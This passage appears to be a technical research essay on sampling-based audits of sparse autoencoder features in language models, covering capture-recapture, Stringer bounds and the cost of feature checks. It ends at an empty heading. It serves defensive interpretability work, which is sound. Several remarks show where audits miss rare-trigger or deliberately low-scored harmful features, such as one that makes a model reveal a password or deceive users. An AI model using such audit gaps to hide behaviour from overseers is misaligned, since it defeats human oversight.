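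A larger dictionary may not solve the problem if its extra entries go to features it already covers. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) assume that training can use each new entry for either a rare feature or a finer division of a common one, such as the ring of months. If finer divisions keep reducing the loss, almost all new entries can go to them. In a simulation with just one common feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million entries covered only 3 million features. Whether this happens in real dictionaries is unknown. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points varied in both direction and distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped helping.

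The unexplained remainder is the only visible sign of what a dictionary lacks. In Claude 3 Sonnet, it made up as much as 35% of the variance. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder, or error vector, in Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of it, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries will not remove it if that trend continues.

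An auditor can't dismiss this nonlinear error as just noise. When Engels and colleagues inserted reconstructions into the model, both parts of the error harmed its predictions in proportion to their size. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it poorly and produced features that were harder to interpret, which suggests that it contains few ordinary features left to list. It may have a structure that a list of directions can't capture. The amount of unexplained variance also doesn't show how many features are missing, since the artificial dictionaries that left 29% of the variance unexplained lacked from 57% to 93% of the features.

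### Estimating missing features from the overlap of two dictionaries

Ecologists often need to count animals they can't see. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. This method, capture-recapture, would let an auditor treat two dictionaries as two catches. If they contain n₁ and n₂ features and share m of them, the estimated total is

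N̂ = n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose the auditor trains a second dictionary of 2,000,000 features and finds that 30% of them match features in the first, as in Llama 3 8B. Then m is 600,000 and the estimate is about 6.7 million features. The two dictionaries together contain 3.4 million distinct features, so about 3.3 million would be missing from both.

The formula assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, and the results from different seeds contradict this. Suppose instead that 600,000 features appear in every dictionary, and that each dictionary fills its other 1.4 million places at random from a pool of 140 million rarer features. Two dictionaries would then share the 600,000 common features and about 14,000 of the rare ones. The overlap would still be about 31%, so the formula would estimate 6.5 million features when the true number was 140.6 million.

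In general, if feature i has probability pᵢ of entering any one dictionary, the estimate comes out at about

N̂ ≈ N · (mean of pᵢ)² / (mean of pᵢ²)

The mean of the squares is larger than the square of the mean whenever the probabilities differ, so unequal probabilities always lower the estimate. Features that no autoencoder can find have a probability of zero, so the estimate leaves them out. Such shared blind spots are likely, since Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly perform poorly on the same tokens as small ones.

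The 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 show how much this could matter. A feature in one dictionary reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average, so the formula would divide the dictionary size, 16,384, by 0.75 and estimate about 21,800 features in total. But about 1,600 features in each dictionary had at most a 5% chance of reappearing. If each such feature had a 5% chance of entering any given dictionary, there would have to be about 32,000 of them for each dictionary to contain 1,600, which is already more than the estimated total. A lower chance would require more.

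That estimate may be too high. If two autoencoders describe the same region of activation space with different directions, the matching rule counts one structure as several features. Failed matches raise the estimate and blind spots lower it, and the auditor can't tell which effect is larger. Training more dictionaries of different types would reveal more of the variation between features, but not the features that every type misses. Low overlap is still a good reason to distrust the list, though high overlap is not evidence that the list is complete.

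### Counting whatever is missing as harmful

Election auditors handle an incomplete list more cautiously. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. They choose ballots from a manifest, which records how many are in each container. Sometimes the manifest is wrong and officials can't find a chosen ballot. In 2012, Jorge Bañuelos and Philip Stark showed that the audit stays valid if officials treat each missing ballot as the worst possible evidence against the reported winner. The method needs only an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, which officials can get from records of who voted.

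Suppose a feature auditor somehow knew that a network had at most 2,222,222 features, of which the dictionary lists 2,000,000. The auditor would draw 3,000 numbers between 1 and 2,222,222 and count any number without a listed feature as harmful. About 300 of the draws would have no listed feature. Even if every listed feature in the sample were harmless, the 95% upper bound would be about 243,000 harmful features, over a hundred times the original bound of 1,994. The auditor would have even a 50% chance of drawing no missing features only if the list lacked fewer than about 460.

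Unlike capture-recapture estimates, this bound would be reliable, but almost any model would fail it. Elections can tolerate worst-case assumptions because few ballots go missing, and the winner's margin is usually larger than the number missing. A safety criterion that rejects a model for a handful of harmful features has no such margin. Feature auditors also lack the upper limit on the number of features that the method needs. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far too many nearly perpendicular directions for its size to provide a useful limit, and an estimate from overlapping dictionaries is likely to be too low.

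An auditor could instead remove the remainder by requiring the developer to run the model on the dictionary's reconstruction x̂ in place of the real activations x. Nothing outside the dictionary could then pass through that layer. The model's predictions would get worse, as Engels and colleagues found when they made this substitution. Later layers could still combine the listed features into something harmful, so the developer would need a dictionary for each of those layers too.

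### Circuits as the sampling unit

Since a circuit can do harm that none of its features would do alone, an auditor might prefer to sample circuits, but the list of possible circuits is much longer. Two million features form about 2 × 10¹² pairs and more than 10¹⁸ groups of three. If an auditor checked 3,000 random pairs and found none harmful, there could still be up to about 2 billion harmful pairs in the full list. Lowering that limit to 2,000 would take about 3 billion checks.

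Testing all of the roughly 4.5 million pairs that the 3,000 sampled features form would almost certainly miss any given harmful pair. Both of its features would have to be in the sample, and the chance of that is only about 1 in 444,000.

Most pairs of features are never active together, so the auditor could restrict the list to those that are. Even 300 features active on one token, more than Claude 3 Sonnet had on average, form only about 45,000 pairs. The auditor could randomly choose a token from ordinary text and then a pair active on it. If no sampled pair were harmful, the auditor could put an upper bound on how often harmful pairs occur in that kind of text, but would learn very little about pairs that become active together only after a rare trigger.

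Attribution graphs, which map how strongly each active feature influences the features in a later layer, offer a more selective list. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how well they predict the effect of removing a feature. In five pairs of public TopK dictionaries for neighbouring layers, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. A standard graph can't predict which features will become active, because it includes only those that were active beforehand. On one pair for a small Pythia model, its median error was 0.74, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li reduced this to 0.12 by also tracking inactive features and recalculating which ones would become active.

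The standard graph did better than the more accurate one when Li used each graph's predictions to estimate how the model's choice between singular and plural verbs would change. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activations than the model had made. Some of the connections in the more accurate graph therefore come from the autoencoder's rule for selecting features, so an auditor who sampled circuits from it would include some mechanisms that the network doesn't have.

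## Sampling by importance when few features matter most

If a small group of features produces most of a model's behaviour, a uniform sample of 3,000 features can give a tight upper bound on the number of harmful ones yet miss that group entirely. Before sampling, an auditor can give each feature an importance weight that represents how much it can affect behaviour, then sample features with higher weights more often. Whether this improves the audit depends on how well the weights reflect the potential for harm.

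### How unevenly features matter

A set of values has a heavy tail if a few very large ones make up much of the total, as with personal wealth. The simplest model is a power law, in which the value at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. If α = 1, the tenth-largest value is a tenth of the largest.

The frequencies at which autoencoder features activate roughly follow a power law. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 to 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B and measured the features on 100,000 new tokens. Frequency fell with rank with exponents of 1.00 to 1.20, and average squared activity with exponents of 1.03 to 1.27. The rarest features were rarer than a power law predicts. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, found a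 similar shortfall beyond about rank 20,000 in autoencoders released by OpenAI. Ayonrinde suggests that rarely active features receive few updates in training, which makes them less useful and therefore rarer still. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial tests that uses a power law by default, also notes that very rare features are hard to learn. The shortfall may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the networks they describe.

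*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's autoencoders, reports instead that the logarithm of frequency is approximately Gaussian, which would mean a thinner tail. The difference matters for an audit. In a dictionary of 2,000,000 features, a power law with an exponent of 1 gives the top 1,000 features about 50% of the total, and an exponent of 1.2 gives them 82%. If the logarithm is Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of ten, they have 16%.

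For the running example, suppose that importance is exactly proportional to 1/rank. The top 1,000 features then carry half the total importance, but a uniform sample of 3,000 misses all of them with probability

(1 − 0.0015)^1,000 ≈ 22%

On average, the sample includes one or two of them. A clean sample still limits the number of harmful features to 1,994, but these could be the 1,994 most important, which carry 54% of the total.

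### Frequency, effect and harm

Frequency is easy to measure, but an auditor cares more about what a feature does to the model's output. The direct test is to change the feature and run the model again, which is slow for two million features. Attribution patching estimates the result from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature's activity changes. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, score feature i by

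aᵢ = average over prompts x of |fᵢ(x) · ∂L/∂fᵢ|

where fᵢ(x) is the feature's activity and L measures how far the output has moved. A single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every feature at once, so an auditor could afford to score the whole dictionary. Sarkar and Deka scored seven dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the largest with about a million features, in around six hours on one graphics processor.

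They measured how concentrated the scores were with the participation ratio, (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ². This equals n if n features share the total equally, so a lower ratio means more concentrated scores. The ratio stayed near 280 as the dictionaries grew from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. In the running example, the importance of a million features falls as 1/rank, which gives a ratio of about 126, so importance there is somewhat more concentrated than these scores.

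Larger dictionaries also added active features faster than influential ones, though this depended on the score threshold for counting a feature as influential. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of features active on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold. The number of influential features grew 4.35-fold at one threshold, but 21-fold at a threshold ten times lower. The scores are also approximate. Their rank correlation was 0.84 with the results of exact patching, but only 0.36 with the effect of setting features to zero.

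Some evidence of heavy tails comes from removing features directly. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) removed single features from a time-series forecasting model and measured the increase in forecast error. The largest increase was about 30 times the median in an early and a middle layer, but only four times the median in the last encoder layer. In a bigger test of 200 features from that last layer, the largest increase was barely above the median. Mishra's procedure replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so part of each increase may be reconstruction error common to all the tests. That would make the features look more alike than they are. Removing 64 features from the last encoder layer together improved the forecasts, although removing any tested feature alone had made them worse. Adding up single-feature effects to get a "total importance" is therefore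 a simplification.

Weighting features by how often they are active could make the influential ones less likely to be sampled. Sarkar and Deka compared 20 autoencoders of four types and found that, in three of the types, rarely active features were more likely to have high scores, with rank correlations between frequency and score from −0.70 to −0.10. In the fourth type, TopK, the correlation was +0.74, which they attribute to the way TopK selects features.

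A feature's correlation with a behaviour is also a poor guide to its influence on that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that the correlation does not in general determine what changing the feature will do. Natural prompts vary the activations in only some directions, and the model could respond in any way to a change in the others. The researchers tested this on autoencoders for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of an answer. Where removal had any effect, predictions from gradients were right in 91–97% of cases, while predictions from a linear fit between the feature's activity and the output were right in only 17–35%, worse than guessing.

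In one example, chosen after the results were known, Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that an activity-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.35 to 0.40.

Gradient scores are therefore the most defensible of the weights that take little compute, but they measure how much a feature matters on the audit's prompts, not its potential for harm. The product fᵢ(x) · ∂L/∂fᵢ is zero whenever the feature is inactive, so a feature that activates only on a rare trigger gets no weight if the prompts don't include that trigger, however much damage it could do. A feature that helps with ordinary grammar can rank near the top even if it is incapable of harm.

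### Why a limit on total harm needs a ceiling

A count of harmful features treats them all as equally bad. An auditor might prefer to put an upper limit on the total harm, h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N, where hᵢ is the harm that feature i would cause in use and is zero for a harmless feature. A clean sample alone can't establish such a limit. Suppose that one of the 2,000,000 features is harmful. A random sample of 3,000 misses it with probability 99.85%, however large its harm. Suppose also that the auditor reports after every clean sample that total harm is at most U. For any choice of U, the harm of that one feature could be 2U, and the report would then be false in 99.85% of audits.

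Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a general version of this result for averages. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, explain that if a method always gives a finite interval for the mean under even one distribution, its guaranteed confidence level across all distributions with a finite mean is zero. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, uses the theorem to show that even when a quantity can't be negative, as with harm, its mean has no useful upper limit without some further restriction.

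*The Kaplan-Wald Confidence Bound for a Nonnegative Mean* presents a way to calculate lower limits on a mean. If a sample contains very harmful features, we can therefore conclude that average harm is at least a certain amount, but a clean sample doesn't let us set an upper limit.

Resampling methods don't avoid the problem. The bootstrap, a popular one, estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the original one and measuring how much the results vary. If every feature in the original sample has zero harm, so does every feature in the new samples, and the bootstrap gives an average harm of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Romano and Wolf use the same case, a sample of all zeros from a distribution with a rare positive value, to show that bootstrap intervals can miss the true mean almost every time.

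A known ceiling on the harm each feature can cause makes it possible to put an upper limit on the total harm. If no feature can cause more than c, and harms add up, then 1,994 harmful features can cause at most 1,994c. Counting harmful features has a ceiling built in, because each feature counts as either 0 or 1. A ceiling on actual harm has to come from knowledge outside the sample. It also has to be low enough for the limit to be useful, which it would not be if a single feature could help someone to cause a catastrophe.

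If the auditor knows a separate ceiling cᵢ for each feature, the natural approach is to use the ceilings as weights and concentrate the checks on the features that could cause the most harm.

### Inspecting the top features in full

The simplest remedy is to divide the dictionary into groups, called strata, and sample each at a different rate. In the running example, the auditor could inspect all 1,500 of the highest-ranked features and draw the other 1,500 at random from the remaining 1,998,500.

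If every feature examined is harmless, the fully inspected stratum adds no uncertainty, and the auditor applies the usual bound to the remaining features. By the rule of three, finding no harmful features in a sample of 1,500 means that at most about 0.2% of the remaining features, or roughly 3,990, could be harmful. That is twice the limit from a uniform sample of 3,000, but none of these features can be among the 1,500 most important. In the worst case, they occupy ranks 1,501 to about 5,490 and carry 8.6% of the total importance, compared with 54% in the worst case for the uniform sample.

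An even split is close to the best one here. If the auditor inspected only the top 1,000 features and sampled 2,000 from the rest, the worst case would be 9.2%. Putting more than half of the checks into the top stratum also raises the worst case, because too few remain for the other features. Using more strata would reduce the worst case further.

### Drawing in proportion to weight

In the limit, stratification gives every feature its own sampling rate. On each draw, the auditor picks feature i with probability wᵢ/W, where wᵢ is its weight and W is the sum of all the weights. The chance of picking a harmful feature is then q, the harmful features' share of the total weight, so the bound for uniform sampling applies to q instead of the harmful share of features. If 3,000 weighted draws find no harmful features, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that harmful features hold at most 0.0998%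 of the total weight. This holds for any weights fixed in advance, but the result is uninformative if the weights measure importance poorly.

Even with good weights, a limit of 0.1% of the total weight can allow for an important harmful feature. When weights fall as 1/rank, the feature at rank r holds 1/(15.09·r) of the total, since the weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,000,000 add up to 15.09. Its share is below 0.0998% for every rank after 66. A clean sample is therefore still consistent with a single harmful feature at rank 67, which is among the most important 0.004% of the dictionary. If the harmful feature were at rank 1,000, the weighted sample would miss it 82% of the time, while a uniform sample would miss it 99.85% of the time. Weighting helps a great deal, but detection at that rank is still unlikely.

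Unequal chances of selection also change how the auditor should interpret any harmful features in the sample. The standard tool is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952, which divides each observation by its probability of entering the sample:

Ŷ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the features in the sample

Here yᵢ is the quantity being measured, such as harm, or 1 for a harmful feature and 0 for a harmless one. With weighted sampling, πᵢ is n·wᵢ/W, capped at 1. A feature with a 2% chance of selection appears in one sample in fifty on average and counts fifty times when it does, so its average contribution is correct. The estimator is therefore unbiased even when the weights are poor.

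However, poor weights make the estimate vary widely from sample to sample. In the running example, a harmful feature found at rank 10,000 would count as about 50 harmful features, and one found at the bottom of the list would count as about 10,000. If the sample contains no harmful features, the estimate is zero whatever the weights, so the auditor still needs an upper bound.

### Monetary-unit sampling and the Stringer bound

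Financial auditors have faced this combination of unequal items and rare errors since at least the 1950s. They compare each item's recorded value with its correct value in a sample of a company's records, and try to put an upper bound on the total overstatement. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* (National Academies Press) describes how Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells worked out a solution with the statistician Frederick Stephan. It became known as monetary-unit sampling because the auditor draws individual dollars and inspects the item each dollar belongs to.

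Suppose a company records five invoices of $300, $800, $600, $200 and $100, a total of $2,000. The auditor wants four draws, so the sampling interval is $500. The auditor lines up the invoices, picks a random starting point in the first $500, say the 250th dollar, and takes every 500th dollar after it. Dollars 250, 750, 1,250 and 1,750 fall in the first four invoices. The $800 and $600 invoices are larger than the interval, so they are always selected. The $100 invoice has a one-in-five chance of selection.

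For each selected invoice, the auditor calculates the taint, the overstatement as a share of the recorded value. In this example, with figures from National Academies Press, the four taints are 10%, 5%, 10% and 25%. Their average, 12.5%, gives an estimated overstatement of $250. The true figure is $280, including $100 from the smallest invoice, which was not sampled and whose entire value was false.

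Standard margins of error for such estimates are unreliable when errors are rare. National Academies Press cites a simulation that drew samples of 100 items from a population in which 1% of items contained errors. The total error was above the upper limit of a standard 95% interval 48.5% of the time, instead of the expected 2.5%. Many samples contain no errors, and the interval then shrinks to zero, as in the bootstrap example.

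The Stringer bound avoids this by starting from the exact bound for a clean sample and adding something for each error found. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, give the formula as

B = Z · [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)·t₁ + (u₂ − u₁)·t₂ + …]

where Z is the total recorded value, uⱼ is the exact upper limit on the error rate after j errors, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the taints from largest to smallest. In a sample of 3,000, u₀ is 0.0998% and u₁ is 0.158%. If one sampled item is overstated by 40% of its value, the bound is 0.0998% + 0.4 × 0.058%, or about 0.123% of the total. Treating the whole item as false would give 0.158%.

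In simulations, the Stringer bound has consistently achieved at least its stated confidence, though it is often much higher than the true error. Berger and colleagues propose a tighter alternative, but it generally can't produce a bound when the sample contains no errors. In that case, the Stringer bound reduces to Z · u₀, the same 0.1% of the total that the weighted feature sample gave.

A feature auditor could also use the fixed interval. With weights of 1/rank and 3,000 draws, the top 198 features each have a weight larger than the interval, so the sample is certain to include them. Independent draws would waste many checks on these features, picking the top one about 199 times. Berger and colleagues describe a standard adjustment that inspects such items once and spreads the remaining draws over the rest. Here, the adjusted sample is certain to include the top 306 features and has at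 least a 95% chance of including each feature down to about rank 320.

### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Monetary-unit sampling depends on the fact that an invoice recorded at $100 can't be overstated by more than $100. The recorded value is both the sampling weight and the ceiling on the error, so every taint is between 0 and 1. Horgan, who compared ways of selecting monetary units, notes that auditors like the method because it directs their efforts to the items that could be overstated the most.

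A feature's measured activity or gradient score does not provide such a ceiling. Suppose a feature's activity averages 0.001 on the audit's prompts because its trigger almost never occurs in them. If someone later supplies the trigger and the activity reaches 50, the ratio of the two, which corresponds to the taint, is 50,000 instead of at most 1, and the Stringer bound no longer holds. The 0.1% limit on harmful weight would still be true, but only for the harmful features' activity during the audit.

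When the model is in use, the developer could clip each feature at the highest level it reached in the audit. This would prevent extreme activations, though the model would perform somewhat worse on unusual inputs. Clipping would not limit how much harm a feature can do, because a feature can make the model reveal a password without being unusually active.

Understated debts are a closer comparison than overstated invoices. National Academies Press reports that errors in the amounts a company owes tend to be understatements. A debt recorded at $1 could really be $1 million, so its recorded value is a poor guide to the possible error, yet that low value gives it almost no chance of selection. A debt recorded at zero has no chance of selection, so auditors have to examine items of zero value separately.

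Sampling by dollar value also directs auditors toward errors. In 55 sets of customer debts, the median error rate was 2.4% when researchers counted items and 4.0% when they counted dollars, because larger items were more likely to contain errors. Nobody has shown that features with high importance scores are similarly more likely to be harmful, and anyone hiding a harmful feature would want it to have a low score.

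Features with scores near zero may make up most of a dictionary. Ayonrinde notes that 65% of the features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 22 million, were dead, meaning that they stayed inactive across a large body of text. Most of these are probably wasted entries, but a sample weighted purely by activity on that text would never include any dead feature.

In the running example, no feature has zero weight, but weighting still makes the 93% of features ranked below about 133,000 less likely to be selected. The last-ranked feature has a one-in-10,000 chance of selection, compared with one in 667 under uniform sampling. A weighted sample with no harmful features is consistent with nearly 30,000 harmful features in the dictionary if they are all at the bottom of the ranking.

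An auditor who doesn't fully trust the weights can make half of the draws uniform and half weighted. Both halves are clean with probability (1 − p)^1,500 · (1 − q)^1,500, where p is the harmful share of features and q is the harmful share of weight. Setting this to 5% shows that p and q together can't exceed about 0.2%, so a single clean result limits both. The table compares the designs for 3,000 checks and weights of 1/rank. Each figure is the worst case still possible, at 95% confidence, after a clean sample.

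| Design | Harmful features | Harmful share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 uniform draws | 1,994 | 54% |
| Top 1,500 in full, 1,500 uniform draws from the rest | 3,990 | 8.6% |
| 3,000 weighted draws | 29,900 | 0.10% |
| 1,500 uniform and 1,500 weighted draws | 3,740 | 0.20% |

The split sample's limit on each measure is twice as loose as the one from the pure design suited to that measure, but it avoids the very weak limit that each pure design gives on the other measure. It is the safer choice when a harmful feature could play either a major part in the model's ordinary behaviour or almost none. It would still miss a single harmful feature with a low score more than 99.9% of the time.

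## Checking a single feature and what it costs

The bounds so far assume the auditor can tell a harmful feature from a harmless one without error. To judge a feature, the auditor has to find inputs that activate it, explain what they have in common, test the explanation on new inputs, change the feature to see how the model's output responds, and decide whether the effect meets the criterion for harm. Suppose one of the 3,000 sampled features is active on text about refunds. It looks harmless, but it could make a customer-service model promise refunds that the company doesn't offer, which would count as deceiving users.

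### Finding activating inputs and explaining them

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran each model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where every feature was active. They then showed a language model 40 short excerpts per feature, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write a brief explanation. Explanations based on the excerpts with the strongest activity were precise but missed cases where the feature was weakly active. Explanations based on excerpts from the whole range of activity covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

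Some features never activate in the text the auditor uses. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer stayed inactive across the 10 million tokens. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% did. An auditor who finds no activating inputs for a sampled feature therefore has a gap in the evidence and should not record it as harmless.

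*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for activating inputs that takes less computation. A software agent puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and records which ones activate the feature. For a single feature, this required the model to process 87% fewer tokens than a scan of a text collection, and it found some activating tokens that the stored examples lacked. The search could still miss a trigger that consists of several words in a particular context. Neither this method nor a scan can show that it has found every input that activates a feature.

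### Testing the explanation

A good explanation of a feature lets someone who has not seen the feature's activity predict it. Paulo and colleagues test this with a second language model. In a detection test, the model uses the explanation to predict which new excerpts activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, it predicts whether the marked tokens in each excerpt are the ones that activated the feature. The rank correlation with human ratings of the explanations was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.59 for detection scores.

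These tests are too easy if the inactive excerpts are random, since hardly any random text is about refunds. Near misses, such as text about discounts or warranties, are more informative. Liu and colleagues combine two measurements:

S = 2·A·B / (A + B)

Here A is the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the feature, and B is the share of near misses that leave it inactive. Suppose the explanation is "refunds for flights" but the feature responds to refunds of every kind. Perhaps 90% of texts about flight refunds activate it, but only 30% of near misses leave it inactive. The score is then 0.45, well below the average of A and B, which is 0.6.

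*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses such failures to improve the explanation. An agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, then revises the explanation where its predictions were wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for 300 features, a revised explanation scored better than the original for 79% of them. One feature's original label concerned knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the revised explanations identified that the text was in informal French, which the label had missed.

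Even a feature that predicts its topic well may be responding to superficial cues. Researchers tested for this in features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, using 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets. Inserting a few associated tokens into text without any reasoning activated 45–90% of these features. For the remaining features, a language model could write text without reasoning that activated them, and could paraphrase real reasoning so that they stayed inactive. A "deception" feature could likewise be responding to words that often accompany deception.

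A feature can also be inactive on much of the text that its explanation covers, and absorption is one cause. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by having a language model write new texts similar to those that had activated each feature. Of 1,347 features with high explanation scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. People rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for further real examples, so poor imitations don't explain the result. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts that activate a feature, was lower in larger dictionaries. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features in their million-entry dictionary, partly because those features activated too rarely, so sensitivity to rare triggers remains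 largely unmeasured.

A high explanation score doesn't show that the network learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, though in the smallest model the random versions scored lower. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

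Random networks apparently preserve enough of language's structure to produce features that are easy to explain. Most of these features responded to one or a few tokens, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to specific tokens. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar weakness in explanation scores for dictionaries that stayed close to their random starting values.

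### How many inputs an explanation needs

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a statistical guarantee for a single explanation. The auditor measures how well each concept in a list of candidates matches the feature on n randomly drawn inputs. With a long list, some concept may match well by luck, so the guarantee has to cover all the candidates at once.

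One measure of the match is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the concept and the feature are either both present or both absent. If there are M candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured accuracy is within

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, with the permitted error probability δ divided equally among the candidates. For 10,000 candidates, 95% confidence and an error of 0.05, the auditor needs

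n = ln(400,000) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,600 inputs

The true accuracy of the winning concept is then at most 0.10 below that of the best concept on the list, because the measurement may overstate the winner's accuracy by up to 0.05 and understate the best concept's by up to 0.05. Adding candidates requires few extra inputs, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of M. Extending the guarantee to all 3,000 sampled features at once would raise the number of inputs needed to only about 4,200.

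But accuracy is a poor measure of how well a feature detects a rare concept. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that occurs in one input per thousand and a feature that is active on 5% of inputs, including 90% of those with the concept. The feature's accuracy is 95%, yet only 1.8% of the inputs that activate it contain the concept. A feature that was never active would have an accuracy of 99.9%, because it would be right about every input without the concept.

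Recall, the share of inputs with the concept that activate the feature, avoids this problem. The same formula applies, except that n counts only inputs that contain the concept. The auditor still needs about 2,600 of those, and if the concept occurs in one input per thousand, the auditor must search about 2.6 million inputs to find them. A language model could write 2,600 texts containing the concept instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to texts generated that way, not to natural ones.

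The guarantee assumes that the inputs are a random sample of those the auditor cares about. It doesn't ensure that any concept on the list matches the feature well, and, like the explanations themselves, it covers only what activates the feature. Yan and colleagues developed and tested the guarantee for image models, although the mathematics also applies to autoencoder features in language models.

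### Changing the feature

Researchers test a feature's effect in several ways. Ablation sets its activity to zero, steering adds a multiple of its direction to the activations, and patching copies its activity from another prompt. Guo and colleagues treat the effect as specific to the intervention, so auditors have to report which intervention they used and how strong it was.

What a feature does often differs from what activates it. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features for which they had well-supported explanations of both, and the two explanations had different meanings for 71% of the features. Most of these pairs were still related, as with a feature that responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. But 7% of the 215 had no clear connection, including a feature that responded to the word "progress" and promoted British English words such as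 "whilst". So the label "refunds" doesn't show whether the feature makes the model explain a refund policy or invent one.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a causal test supports a label based on a feature's activity. The researchers labeled a feature if a particular next token was more than four times as common where the feature was active as it was overall. None of their 16 artificial features, such as random directions, met this criterion. They then removed the real features that met it most strongly. Only 45% of these clearly affected predictions of their own token more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The share for real features ranged from 24% to 58% across the four model layers tested. A strong association is useful evidence, but more than half of the causal claims based on it would lack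 support. Some of those claims could still be true, since the removal test can miss small effects.

Ablation can also miss a feature when the dictionary entry that matches its direction doesn't activate with it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a small artificial model whose true features were known. A dictionary is usually said to have recovered a feature if one of its entries has almost the same direction, ignoring sign. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 features recovered in this sense (77%) were causally inert, because the matching entry was never active when the feature was present. In a well-trained one, only 2 of 22 were inert. In GPT-2 small, 1 of 7 was inert, but seven features are too few to give a reliable rate.

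The inert features in the well-trained autoencoder came from pairs that point in opposite directions. An entry that matches one member of a pair also matches the other apart from its sign, but it is active for only one of them because its activity can't be negative. Ablating the entry has no effect on the other feature, yet steering along the same line changes that feature strongly. An auditor who used only ablation would conclude that the entry had nothing to do with the behaviour, so a thorough check needs both tests.

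### Judging harm

Language models can help find the features most worth judging. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite queries about sensitive subjects to remove the sensitive concept and change as little else as possible. They kept the features that were active mainly on the original queries, which left 1,758 safety-related features of a Qwen model, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. The explanations of the features were fairly weak, with an average correlation between predicted and real activity of 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the autoencoder. Like topic labels, paired queries can't be used to distinguish harmful features from those behind refusals.

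The auditor therefore has to look at the model's answers. For the refund feature, the auditor could collect prompts that activate it and run each one twice, once normally and once with the feature removed, with any randomness in the model switched off. A trial counts as harmful if the normal answer deceives the user and the other answer does not. Suppose a feature counts as harmful if at least 10% of its trials are harmful.

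Someone still has to decide which answers are deceptive. A language model could do this, but it would add errors of its own. When Liu and colleagues had two language models judge whether explanations matched features' effects on the output, the models agreed on only 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions, and judging whether a promise is deceptive is probably harder.

### Confidence sequences and e-values

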